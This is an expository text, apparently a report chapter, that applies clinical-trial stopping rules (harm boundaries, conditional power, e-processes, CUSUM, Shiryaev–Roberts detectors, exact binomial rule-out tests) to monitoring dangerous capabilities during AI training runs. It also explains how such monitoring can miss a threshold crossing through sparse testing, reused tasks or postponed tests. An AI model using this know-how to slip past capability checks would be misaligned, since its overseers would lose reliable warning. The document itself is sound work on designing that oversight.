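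The breast cancer statistic crossed its limit only because the test gave less weight to events soon after a woman joined. Without the weights, it was −2.05 and would not have crossed. The designers had chosen the weights years earlier because they expected hormones to act slowly. The reduced weight applied for up to ten years for cancer and three for heart disease. It made the test less sensitive to early heart attacks and strokes, and from 1998 the board asked to see unweighted results too.

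Neither trial shows that an easier harm boundary changed the outcome. CAST's first harm boundary was as strict as its boundary for benefit, and the breast cancer result of −3.19 would also have crossed a limit of −2.68. The argument for asymmetric limits is that one of the two mistakes is worse than the other.

### A harm boundary for a training run

Suppose a developer follows the Women's Health Initiative and doubles the error it allows for harm, from 5% to 10% over five looks with fresh tasks. The error allowed at each look then rises from 1.0% to 2.1%, and the alarm score on the 100-task test with a 20% threshold falls from 31 to 29. The chance that a model with a true pass rate of 30% triggers the alarm at a given look rises from 45% to 62%, while the standard for an all-clear stays the same.

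A global index would work poorly for AI training if it combined different dangers. In a drug trial, fewer hip fractures can partly make up for more strokes, but a model's ignorance of biology does not make up for its skill at breaking into computers. A developer that waited for a combined index to look bad could miss a model that is dangerous in only one way. An index of several tests of the same capability would be more useful because it would guard against a fault in any one test. Anderson and colleagues stress that the index must be specified in advance, so that nobody can choose its components to suit the results.

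In 2000 and 2001, the hormone trial's board arranged for participants to be told about the early heart attacks, strokes and clots, although no disease boundary had been crossed and the trial continued. A developer could similarly set a score, below the one for a pause, that triggers more tests or a notice to outsiders.

### Conditional power

Assessing futility means forecasting the trial's final result. The usual measure is conditional power (CP), the probability, given the data so far, that the trial would produce a significant result if it ran to its planned end.

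Let t be the information fraction and define B(t) = Z√t. This quantity behaves like a running sum, scaled so that B(1) is the final test statistic. The part still to come, B(1) − B(t), is independent of the data so far. It follows a normal curve with mean θ(1 − t) and variance 1 − t, where θ is the expected value of the final statistic. If the trial needs a final statistic above z_α, then

CP = 1 − Φ[(z_α − B(t) − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t)]

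Suppose a trial is halfway through, with Z = 1.0 and z_α = 1.96. B(0.5) is 1.0 × √0.5, or 0.707. If the current trend continues, the second half should add another 0.707, so the expected final value, θ, is 1.414. This is 0.546 short of 1.96. Dividing the shortfall by √0.5 gives 0.772, and a standard normal draw exceeds 0.772 about 22% of the time, so the trial has about a 22% chance of ending above 1.96 under the current trend.

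Conditional power depends heavily on the assumed effect, θ. In a trial designed for 90% power, the planned θ is 3.24, which gives a conditional power of 70%. If the drug does nothing, conditional power is 4%. Boards often consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10% or 20%, and the University of Washington lectures treat the planned effect as the usual basis for calculating it. Using the planned effect leads to later and fewer stops than using the current trend.

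A futility limit cannot replace a harm boundary. The lectures give the conditional power for CAST in April 1989, when the trial had already crossed its harm boundary. Assuming that the drugs would reduce deaths by 25% from then on, conditional power was 33% with the original target of 425 events and 10% with the revised target of 300. A futility rule that stopped the trial if conditional power fell below 20% would have let it continue under the original target, while patients on encainide and flecainide were dying at about two and a half times the placebo rate.

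Futility stops can also be mistaken. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, ended early because its conditional power was about 10%, but the final analysis found a significant benefit. The early analysis had used the investigators' judgements of whether the disease had progressed, whereas the final one used a central review and included extra follow-up.

### Beta spending and binding limits

Each check for futility adds to the chance of giving up on a drug that works. β is the total chance of missing a real effect of the planned size. A beta-spending function sets how much of β the futility checks may use by each stage, just as an ordinary spending function does for the chance of a false alarm.

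Suppose β is 10% and an O'Brien–Fleming type of function releases 2% of it by the halfway point. If the planned effect is real, Z at that point averages 3.24 × √0.5, or 2.29, and falls below 0.24 in 2% of trials, so the futility limit is 0.24. If the drug has no effect, Z would fall below this limit in 59% of trials, and those trials would stop halfway. A trial with Z = 1.0 would continue.

A futility limit can reduce power only slightly. According to the lectures, if a trial stops whenever conditional power under the planned effect is at or below γ, its chance of missing a real effect is at most β/(1 − γ), however often the board looks. With β at 10% and γ at 20%, that chance is at most 12.5%. *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines* describes a rule by Freidlin and colleagues that stops once the 95% confidence interval excludes the planned effect,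 which reduces power by about 1%.

A futility limit is binding if the trial must stop when its results cross the limit. The statistician can then lower the boundary for benefit slightly, because these stops prevent some false positives. In the example above, the final boundary would fall from 1.96 to about 1.95. If the board later ignored the futility limit, the false positive rate would rise from 2.5% to about 2.6%. With a non-binding limit, the statistician calculates the boundary for benefit as if no futility limit existed, so overriding the limit cannot raise the false positive rate above 2.5%. The lectures recommend non-binding limits because boards may override them.

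### Two meanings of futility in a training run

A clinical trial tests for benefit, so reaching its futility limit means only that the trial is unlikely to show benefit. Tests during a training run could be meant either to raise an alarm or to give an all-clear, so futility could mean two different things. If an alarm is unlikely because the model will probably never reach the threshold, the developer can test less and keep training. But if the tests will probably never show that the model is safe, the developer should stop training now.

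The same score can support both conclusions. Suppose testers plan to run 200 tasks on one frozen checkpoint, and the model passes 16 of the first 100. This is 4 points below the 20% threshold, and the standard error is 4 points, so Z is 1.0 in the direction of safety with half the information collected. By the calculation above, the full test has about a 22% chance of giving an all-clear at the 2.5% level if the current trend continues. (Exact arithmetic gives 17%, because scores are whole numbers.) The chance of an alarm at the same level is about one in a million. A developer interested only in alarms would see the second hundred tasks as a waste of money, while one that needed an all-clear would have reason to stop the run.

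Low conditional power for an all-clear may only mean that the test is too small. If the model's true rate is 16%, a test of about 750 tasks would have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 20%. If the true rate is 19%, the test would need about 12,400 tasks to have the same chance. The developer should work out what a larger test could achieve before ending a run for this reason. But further training will usually make an all-clear harder to get, since dangerous abilities tend to grow.

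The case for lighter testing depends on a forecast of that growth. The formula for conditional power assumes that θ stays the same, as it does for a drug or a frozen checkpoint. During a training run the model changes, so the developer has to predict how. Suppose three checkpoints have pass rates of 2%, 3% and 4.5%. Steady growth in the log-odds would put the fifth checkpoint at about 10%, still far below the threshold, so the developer skips the fourth test and cuts the fifth to 25 tasks. If the true pass rate jumps to 30% just after the third checkpoint, the developer won't test again until the fifth. The smaller test would have only a 32% chance of detecting the crossing at the 5% level, compared with 70% for 100 tasks.

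This mistake is worse than wrongly stopping a clinical trial for futility, which may lose a useful drug but exposes no more patients to it. A developer that wrongly forecasts slow growth keeps training while running fewer of the tests that could reveal the error.

If β is the chance of missing a crossing, beta spending partly answers the complaint that an error budget protects only the developer. The developer would state the size of crossing that matters and limit the total chance that lighter testing misses it. But the calculation covers only the jumps that the growth model allows for, so a sensible plan would keep some full-size tests on a fixed schedule whatever the forecast.

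The two uses of futility also differ in how binding they should be. Permission to test less should never be binding, because testing more does no harm. There is a better case for requiring a developer to stop when an all-clear is out of reach, because that is the limit it will be tempted to override. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety* recommends that a sponsor who continues past a non-binding limit record its reasons and recalculate the trial's chance of success. This seems a reasonable minimum for a training run.

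### Why the score behind a pause is usually too high

Stopping a trial early biases its estimate, and the same bias affects the score that triggers a pause. The table shows the size of this bias on the 100-task test when a single score of 28 or more triggers a pause.

| True pass rate | Chance of an alarm | Average score when there is an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4% | 29.3 |
| 25% | 28% | 30.3 |
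| 30% | 70% | 32.2 |
| 40% | over 99% | 40.1 |

The exaggeration is large when the model is near the threshold and almost disappears when the model is far above it. Scores that lead to an all-clear understate the model's capability instead. A single test gives an all-clear at a score of 13 or lower, and when a model exactly at the threshold gets an all-clear, its average score is 12.

Clinical researchers disagree about how serious this bias is. In 2010 Bassler and colleagues compared trials that had stopped early for benefit with matching trials that had not. The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the others, which made the treatments look considerably better, and the gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events. Berry, Carlin and Connor replied that early stopping does not cause substantive bias. Scott Berry and Kert Viele set out the objection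 on the podcast In the Interim...: bias is an average over every result a trial could have had, and it is an error to measure it only in trials that stopped early for success. (Berry and Connor work for a company that designs trials of this kind.)

Both sides can be right because they average over different sets of trials. The objection does little to reassure a developer that has just paused, since the developer is looking at one of the selected results. The score is still a good reason to pause, but a poor measure of how far the model has passed the threshold.

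When testers remeasure the checkpoint with new tasks, the score will usually be lower, and a lower score alone should not end the pause. If the developer resumed training whenever the second score was below 28, it would cancel 72% of its correct alarms for a model with a true rate of 25%. The developer would do better to resume only if the new test meets the standard for an all-clear, or once stronger safeguards are ready.

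Estimates of real harms also shrink when rechecked. When the breast cancer statistic in the hormone trial crossed its boundary, the statisticians added two months of data before the board met, and the statistic moved from −3.19 to −2.92, still past the limit. In CAST, the rate of sudden death and cardiac arrest on the drugs was 6.4 times the placebo rate in September 1988, when the figures still included moricizine. For encainide and flecainide alone, it was 3.6 times the placebo rate in the preliminary report and 2.6 times after all the late records arrived.

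## The case for monitoring that may stop at any time

A fixed schedule of checks suits a clinical trial, which has an enrolment target and a planned end. A training run may have neither, and developers can extend a run that is going well, restart it from an earlier checkpoint, or add tests when a score surprises them. Some statisticians would therefore drop the schedule and use a method whose limit on false alarms holds whenever anyone checks the results and whatever their reason for stopping.

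Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) argue in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that decades of telling researchers not to peek at their data have achieved little. In a survey they cite, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant. The lead author of a well-known study of "power posing" tested subjects in small batches, checking the effect after each. She later wrote, "Back then this did not seem like p-hacking. It seemed like saving money". Ramdas and colleagues want methods that stay valid when researchers peek.

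### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945) introduced the first such method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test compares two exact hypotheses after every observation. Suppose the threshold for a rare ability is a true pass rate of 5%, and the developer wants to detect a rate of 15%. A success is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3. Each failure multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895.

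The test ends in favour of the higher rate if the ratio reaches an upper boundary A, and in favour of the lower rate if it falls to a lower boundary B. To find A, consider all the sequences of results that end at the upper boundary. Each is at least A times as likely at 15% as at 5%. Their total probability is 1 − β at the higher rate, where β is the chance of missing it, and α at the lower rate. So 1 − β is at least A times α. The same argument applies to B, and Wald's boundaries are

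A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 10%, A is 18 and B is 0.105. The test then needs roughly 40 trials on average, whichever of the two rates is true. A fixed-size test with nearly the same error rates needs 67 trials. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true.

On a frozen checkpoint, the lower boundary lets testers stop early with an all-clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's procedure for showing that a capability is absent also stops early. During training, an all-clear doesn't apply to the next checkpoint, so monitoring has to continue. Without the lower boundary, a model that stays at 15% will eventually trigger the alarm, so β is zero and the upper boundary becomes 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%.

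### Evidence as winnings

Ramdas and colleagues explain the method as a bet. A tester starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every trial, at odds that would be fair if the pass rate were 5%. Each success triples the money and each failure leaves 89.5% of it. If the rate really is 5%, the expected result of each bet is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the tester has no way to win on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the rate is above 5%.

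Five successes in 20 trials give evidence of 3⁵ × 0.895¹⁵, or about 46, which is above the alarm threshold of 20. Four successes give about 14, which is below it. The order of successes also matters, because the tester checks after every trial. If the fourth success had come by trial 16, the evidence would already have reached 20. The table shows the full rule for the first 60 trials.

| Success | Latest trial at which it triggers the alarm |
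|---|---|
| 3rd | 5 |
| 4th | 16 |
| 5th | 27 |
| 6th | 38 |
| 7th | 49 |
| 8th | 60 |

An e-process is a running total that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule the tester uses for stopping. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). To see why, suppose the tester stops as soon as the total reaches 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, those cases alone would bring the expected value above 1, which the definition rules out.

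The limit on the chance of a false alarm holds even if the checks continue forever. In this example the true chance is under 4%, because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it.

Evidence that falls short of the alarm threshold can still be interpreted. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) notes that 1 divided by the highest value reached so far is an upper limit on a p-value. A peak of 13.7 (the exact value for four successes in 20) therefore corresponds to a p-value of at most 7.3%, even if the evidence later falls. The article also warns against saying that Ville's inequality "authorizes" anyone to continue an experiment, since a theorem is only mathematics.

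Testers have to aim the bet at a particular alternative rate. If they aim it at 15% and the true rate is below 9.2%, the bet almost certainly shrinks towards zero in the long run. Between 5% and 9.2% its average value still grows, but only because of rare lucky runs. This test will therefore probably never detect a model at 8%, even though that model has crossed the threshold. Testers can hedge by splitting the stake, for instance putting half on 15% and half on 30%. At worst this halves the evidence, which adds about ten trials when the true rate is 15%.

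### Why a changing model does not break the guarantee

Suppose that the first checkpoint has a pass rate of 1%, the second 4% and the third 2%. In general, if the next trial has a success rate p, the evidence grows on average by a factor of

3p + 0.895(1 − p)

This is exactly 1 when p is 5% and less than 1 when p is lower (0.937 at 2%, for example). The tester therefore can't expect to gain at any checkpoint at or below the threshold, and Ville's inequality applies to the whole run without any assumption about how the ability grows. If every checkpoint so far has had a rate of 5% or less, the chance that the alarm has gone off is at most 5%.

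Monitoring that may stop at any time can use old results without a growth curve, whereas the methods for fixed schedules either needed one or discarded the old results. The developer can also choose when to test next based on the scores so far, or extend the run, without using up an error budget.

The guarantee depends on fresh tasks. It requires the pass rate to be at most 5% given everything the testers have already seen, and if they reuse a task, they have already seen its result. Suppose a model with a true rate of 5% passes 10 tasks out of 100 (luck alone would produce 10 or more passes about 3% of the time). This result multiplies the evidence by 2.65. If the testers give the next three checkpoints the same 100 tasks and get the same results, the evidence rises to about 50 by the fourth round because they have counted the same lucky result four times.

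### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single moment chosen in advance. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) traces the idea of a confidence sequence to a 1970 paper by Herbert Robbins.

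Testers can build a confidence sequence from e-processes. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on auditing mislabelled data, runs two bets against each candidate value, one that the true value is higher and one that it is lower. A candidate drops out for good once either bet reaches 2/α, which is 40 for a 95% sequence. The remaining candidates form the interval.

A simpler version runs one bet against each candidate pass rate, with the stake spread evenly over all possible pass rates, and removes the candidate when the bet reaches 20 times its starting value. After 5 successes in 20 trials, this gives an interval from 5.1% to 58%, compared with 8.7% to 49% for a standard 95% interval. The first interval is wider because it has to stay valid no matter when someone looks at the results.

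These intervals assume one true pass rate, so they are suited to a single checkpoint. Across a training run, only the lower limit still has a clear meaning, and only if it comes from bets that the rate is higher. In that case, it shows that the model's pass rate has exceeded the limit at some point so far, though not necessarily now.

### When old results delay the alarm

The e-process has a serious weakness in long runs, because a low success rate early on makes it slow to detect a later rise. After 100 trials with 2 successes, the evidence stands at 3² × 0.895⁹⁸, or about 0.00017. If the model's success rate then jumps to 15%, the evidence has to grow more than 100,000-fold to reach 20. This takes about 170 trials on average, compared with about 50 from a fresh start.

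The longer the model stays safe, the longer the test takes to detect a jump in the rate. After 1,000 trials at a rate of 5%, detecting a jump to 15% would take about 770 more trials. After 1,000 trials at 2%, it would take nearly 1,300. The test controls false alarms throughout, but a developer with a long record of reassuring results would learn very late that the model had crossed the threshold.

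Statisticians who monitor factories and computer networks face the same difficulty, and their methods for it go by the name of change detection. The classic one is E. S. Page's CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps the same multipliers but never carries a deficit forward:

M(n) = L(n) × max[M(n−1), 1]

Here L(n) is 3 for a success and 0.895 for a failure. If the evidence falls below 1, the tester resets it to 1 before the next trial. In effect, the tester considers only the most suspicious recent stretch of results.

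A test that restarts endlessly will eventually give a false alarm, so an error budget for an unlimited run no longer makes sense. The usual measure of false alarms is instead the average run length, the average number of trials before a false alarm if the model never crosses the capability threshold. The detection delay is the number of trials between a real crossing and the alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) defines the average delay over the cases in which no alarm has gone off before the crossing.

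Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show that an alarm at M = 10,000 guarantees an average run of at least 10,000 trials. On a logarithmic scale this boundary is 9.21. When the true rate is 15%, each trial adds on average

0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 = 0.0703

to the logarithm of the evidence. Dividing 9.21 by 0.0703 gives a delay of about 131 trials. Shin and colleagues' full upper limit, which allows for the variation between trials, is about 170.

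CUSUM's detection delay is the same whether the model was safe for 100 trials or 10,000. After 100 safe trials, CUSUM has only a small advantage over the ordinary e-process because its boundary is much higher. After 1,000, it needs 131 more trials to detect the change, while the e-process needs at least 770.

### E-detectors

CUSUM was designed for cases where testers know the exact distribution of results before and after the change. An e-detector extends the method to cases where they know much less. It is a running measure whose expected value, at any stopping time, is no larger than the expected number of trials so far, provided no change has occurred. One way to build it is to start a new e-process at every trial and add them all up. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, and it has a simple formula too:

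M(n) = L(n) × [M(n−1) + 1]

The alarm goes off when M reaches 10,000. On average, M can't exceed the number of trials, so the average number of trials before a false alarm must be at least 10,000. With the same boundary, the Shiryaev–Roberts sum never raises the alarm later than CUSUM, because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts sum when testers have too little information to calculate a better boundary for CUSUM.

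One test of the method used the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. It used only the points difference in each game, assumed to be at most 80. The detector was set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The example resembles a training run in that the team's average and variability changed from season to season and no standard distribution fitted the scores.

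A boundary of 10,000 is often stricter than necessary. In the pass-or-fail example, CUSUM's true average run is around 300,000 trials by a rough calculation. A logarithmic boundary of about 5.8 would be enough for an average run of 10,000, and would cut the delay from about 131 trials to about 83. Testers can calculate this here because they know the worst case is a model that stays at exactly 5%, but they often can't for more complicated scores.

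A developer that knows how long a run will last can convert an average run length into an error budget. Suppose testers stop at the alarm or after n trials, whichever comes first. The average value of M at that point is at most n, and M is at least 10,000 at any false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most n/10,000. Over 500 trials, that is 5%. A developer that plans 2,000 trials and wants the same 5% limit would set the boundary at 40,000, which would raise the delay from 131 trials to about 151.

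Limiting the chance of a false alarm over a run with no planned end is harder. Shin and colleagues explain that a detector can do this by giving less and less initial weight to the e-processes it starts later. But the delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens. An AI developer may prefer an occasional unnecessary pause. A false alarm every 10,000 trials is tolerable if the pause lasts a few days and ends with a proper test of the suspect checkpoint.

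### How far apart to test

How much training passes during a delay of a given number of trials depends on how the trials are spread over the run. For a developer that can conduct at most 1,000 trials during a run and uses CUSUM with a boundary of 9.21, the table shows the approximate share of the run that passes between a sudden crossing and the alarm. The figures are based on a crossing that falls, on average, halfway between two looks and on the average number of trials needed for detection.

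| Testing plan | Rate jumps to 15% | Rate jumps to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 looks of 100 trials | 15% of the run | 5% |
| 50 looks of 20 trials | 13% | 3% |
| 50 looks of 50 trials | 5% | 1% |

Splitting the same trials into smaller looks helps a little with a moderate jump and more with a large one. The third plan does far better, but it uses 2,500 trials. Evidence accumulates across looks, so small, frequent tests carry no statistical penalty, although each look takes staff time and computing.

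A gradual rise is harder to catch than a jump. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.1 for each 1% of the run, the pass rate takes about 12% of the run to go from 5% to 15%. For the first half of that time, the rate is below 9.2%, the level under which the evidence for an alarm tends to shrink. With 1,000 trials spread evenly over the run, the alarm would come about 18% of the run after the rate crossed 5%, when it had reached roughly 24%. The developer would need about 5,000 trials to get the alarm by the time the rate reached 15%.

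This is a good reason to place the threshold well below the dangerous level. The gap has to cover how much the capability can grow between checks and while evidence builds up.

Some people propose that developers should steadily shorten the intervals between tests as a model approaches the abilities of the best existing models. This would use trials more efficiently in the example above. Suppose the developer tests lightly at first and moves to 50 trials for each 1% of the run once the pass rate reaches 3%. The stretch from 3% to 15% then takes about 870 trials, which leaves 130 of the original 1,000 for the early part of the run. The developer gets roughly the same protection as from 5,000 evenly spaced trials.

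The schedule is weakest early on, when testing is light, because a sudden jump could carry the model past the threshold, and 130 trials are too few to estimate reliably when the rate passes 3%. The developer could also increase testing in response to growth in training compute or progress on ordinary benchmarks. With an e-process, the limit on false alarms still holds if the schedule depends on any of these signals.

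Developers could also abuse the freedom to choose when to test. Ville's inequality limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that tests take place. A developer whose evidence has climbed to 15 could postpone the next test until the run is finished and truthfully report that no alarm had gone off. To protect the public, a rule of this kind therefore needs to restore part of the fixed schedule by setting a minimum number of trials for each stage of training, while allowing more.

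### Testers who go looking for trouble

A random sample of tasks may miss a dangerous ability that appears only in one narrow area. Skilled testers follow up whatever looks suspicious, but this breaks the assumptions of most statistical tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes, which remain valid when testers choose tasks this way. They were looking for weaknesses, but the same mathematics applies to dangerous abilities if success and failure are swapped.

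Zhou and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the system performs acceptably on every group of cases above a certain size. The auditor may choose the next group to sample after seeing all the previous results, because under this hypothesis no choice of group gives a bet that is profitable on average. They also test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a weak group within a set number of observations. Rejecting this second hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit.

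The first experiment simulated right and wrong answers to 448 difficult science questions, and in some versions the system was made weak at chemistry. Each audit could use up to 250 observations. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could establish it with 15 to 25. Among auditors who had to learn as they went, the most powerful method combined a bet that adjusted to the results with a Shiryaev–Roberts sum. The sum helped because an auditor who is still learning finds few failures at first and more later, which looks just like a change in the system.

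Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness and passed the faulty system. Zhou and colleagues call this result mathematically correct, since the system did pass those audits, but warn that people could mistake it for proof that the system is sound. In their second experiment, which used a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes, the methods ranked in a similar order.

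They also prove that an all-clear cannot come as early as an alarm. The auditor can report a weakness as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α. But before the budget is spent, no valid method can have a higher chance of passing a system correctly than of passing one wrongly, because the auditor might find the weakness on the next attempt. In capability testing, testers who are still exploring therefore have no statistical basis for clearing a model, however good the results look so far.

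All of this work concerns finished systems. Its conclusions depend partly on the auditor's skill as well as on the statistics, because a weak auditor will pass almost anything.

### The price in power

The main objection to monitoring that may stop at any time is that it detects a real effect less often with the same number of trials. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 observations and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary test at the end detects the effect 91% of the time. A test using Wald's likelihood ratio detects it 79% of the time, even when set to exactly the right effect size. If the effect size has to be estimated from the data, the detection rate falls to 47%.

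Holmes and Walker found a similar gap with a smaller effect and about 500 observations. Their comparison puts the e-process at a disadvantage because its bet was designed for effects much larger than the true one. By a standard approximation, a likelihood ratio designed for the true effect would have had about 80% power instead of 44%. The last row of the table shows the same comparison for the example of 5% against 15%.

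| Example | Ordinary test at the end | Likelihood ratio aimed at the true effect | E-process that does not know the effect | Converted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koning and van Meer, 100 observations | 91% | 79% | 47% | 91% |
| Holmes and Walker, about 500 observations | 90% | about 80% | 44% | 91% |
| Pass-or-fail test, 67 trials | 89% | 78% | – | – |

Analyzing the data five times on a fixed schedule with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries typically reduces power by only one or two percentage points, much less than an ordinary e-process does. A developer that knows how many trials it will run, and can be trusted to keep to its schedule, would therefore lose considerable power by using an ordinary e-process instead.

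The last column shows a way to avoid most of this loss. Both papers start from an ordinary test with a fixed maximum number of observations, N. After each observation, the tester assumes that the null hypothesis is true for all remaining observations and calculates the test's conditional power, which is the probability that the test will reject the null hypothesis by observation N. If this probability is already very high, the remaining observations are unlikely to change the result, so the tester can stop.

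Holmes and Walker stop when the probability reaches 0.95. To keep the total false alarm rate at 5%, they run the final test at the 4.75% level. Raising the maximum from 500 observations to 509 makes up for the lost power. When the effect is real, the test stops after 400 observations on average.

The method was also applied to a trial of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,397 patients. The probability passed 0.95 after 7 months of a 15-month analysis, and the early result agreed with the final one.

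Koning and van Meer don't require a stopping level below 1. They show that any valid test with a fixed N has a version that remains valid at every earlier moment and gives the same result at the end. The probability can also serve as the significance level for a new test. If it is 30% when the developer decides to change the plan, testers may drop the original test and run a new one at the 30% level. Averaged over all the ways the first test could have gone, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. This would help a developer that has to replace a flawed set of tasks halfway through.

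An e-process can be used in the same way by multiplying the evidence by α, so that evidence of 13.7 becomes a probability of 68%. If testing has to end there, a tester could draw a random number and raise the alarm with that probability. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) proves a version of Ville's inequality that permits this, and in Koning and van Meer's example it raises the power of the likelihood ratio from 79% to 84%. But a company seems unlikely to halt a costly training run because of a random number, and a regulator seems unlikely to accept one as a reason for continuing.

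Converted tests suit a frozen checkpoint, where N is known and the ability does not change, much better than a whole training run. Suppose the plan is for 1,000 trials with a threshold of 5%, so the final test needs more than 60 successes to raise an alarm. If the model's rate is 2% for the first 800 trials and 15% for the last 200, it will have about 46 successes at the end. The test would have almost no chance of detecting that the model had reached three times the threshold, because it averages the new results with the old. CUSUM would usually raise the alarm before the last 200 trials ended.

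## The case for pausing unless danger can be ruled out

A developer using an error budget, a harm boundary or an e-process assumes a model is safe until tests show otherwise, and so can keep training when results are weak or ambiguous. The rule-out standard reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the model has crossed the capability threshold, and training continues only if tests show that it has not. Clinical statisticians do something similar in non-inferiority trials, where they try to rule out that a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

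Much of the appeal of the rule-out standard is that it gives developers a reason to test well. A small test can hardly ever rule out danger, so a developer that wants to keep training has to run a good one. When the null hypothesis is instead that the model is safe, the same developer gains from testing badly, because a small test rarely raises an alarm.

### An exact test for absence

Let p₀ be the threshold, and suppose the model succeeds in k of n independent trials. The p-value is the chance of k or fewer successes if the true rate is exactly p₀:

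P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. If this chance is 5% or less, the developer can reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. A model further past the threshold would be even less likely to score so low, so the test wrongly clears a dangerous model at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of the normal curve, which is a poor approximation when successes are rare.

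With no successes, the formula simplifies to (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For a threshold of 5%, 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, so it takes 59 trials without a success to exclude a 5% rate at 95% confidence. Excluding a 1% rate takes 299 trials, and excluding 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold.

A plan that allows no successes will also stop many safe models. A model with a true success rate of 1%, a fifth of the threshold, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials. The developer can allow a few successes by running more trials.

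| Successes allowed | Trials to exclude a 5% rate | Chance of an all-clear if the true rate is 1% | Chance of an all-clear if the true rate is 2% | Trials to exclude a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% | 913 |

Power here means the chance that a safe model is cleared, and the third and fourth columns give points on power curves like those that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive. Their paper, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, applies these tests to published evaluations and finds that several well-known negative results are underpowered. This is easy to see from the arithmetic, since ten failed attempts exclude only success rates above 26%, and a model that succeeds one time in twenty would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time.

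Testing in sequence reduces the average number of trials needed. The developer can reverse Wald's likelihood ratio so that each failure counts as evidence for a success rate of 1% over a rate of 5%. If the developer gives an all-clear when the ratio reaches 20, the model needs 73 trials without a success, and each success adds 40 more. A model whose true rate is 1% gets its all-clear after about 120 trials on average, a third fewer than the 181 in the last row of the table. This is in line with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's figure of up to 40%.

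The Bonferroni and Simes corrections can be used when testing several capabilities at once. Bonferroni divides the 5% significance level by the number of capabilities, so with three of them each test must reach a p-value of 1.67% or lower, and ruling out a 5% rate takes 80 clean trials instead of 59. Simes is more lenient because it compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 1.67%, 3.33% and 5%.

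A developer needs to correct for multiple testing if it acts on each all-clear separately, for example by dropping the safeguards against biological misuse once the biology test is clean. It doesn't need the correction if it continues training only after an all-clear on every capability. A model that is dangerous in any one way then has at most a 5% chance of being cleared, because it has to pass the test for that danger. However, this rule also pauses safe models more often. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all three only 73% of the time.

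The trials also have to be independent. Running one task 59 times without success shows only that the model's success rate on that task is below 5%. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never manages a given task, running six tasks ten times each provides six independent trials rather than sixty, and six failures exclude only success rates above 39%.

When a behaviour is very rare, even a large test that finds no instances of it provides little evidence about its rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses about a model, that it produces harmful output in 0.1% of trials or in 0.05%. If 520 trials produce nothing harmful, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance. If exactly one of the 520 trials produced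 harmful output, that chance would be 61%.

### Stopping a test because it is precise enough

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation early when the credible interval (the range that probably contains the true score) is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. The default target is a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool in nine settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, combining three kinds of scoring with low, middling and high performance. The tool would have cut between 57% and 97% of the trials, and scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average.

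A precise estimate doesn't necessarily rule out danger. An interval from 0.5% to 5% meets the default target for precision but doesn't rule out a success rate above a 1% threshold. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping is most dangerous when a model succeeds only rarely, since one rare success can be exactly what the test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The interval must then be less than 1 point wide, which by a simple calculation takes roughly 350 trials without a success.

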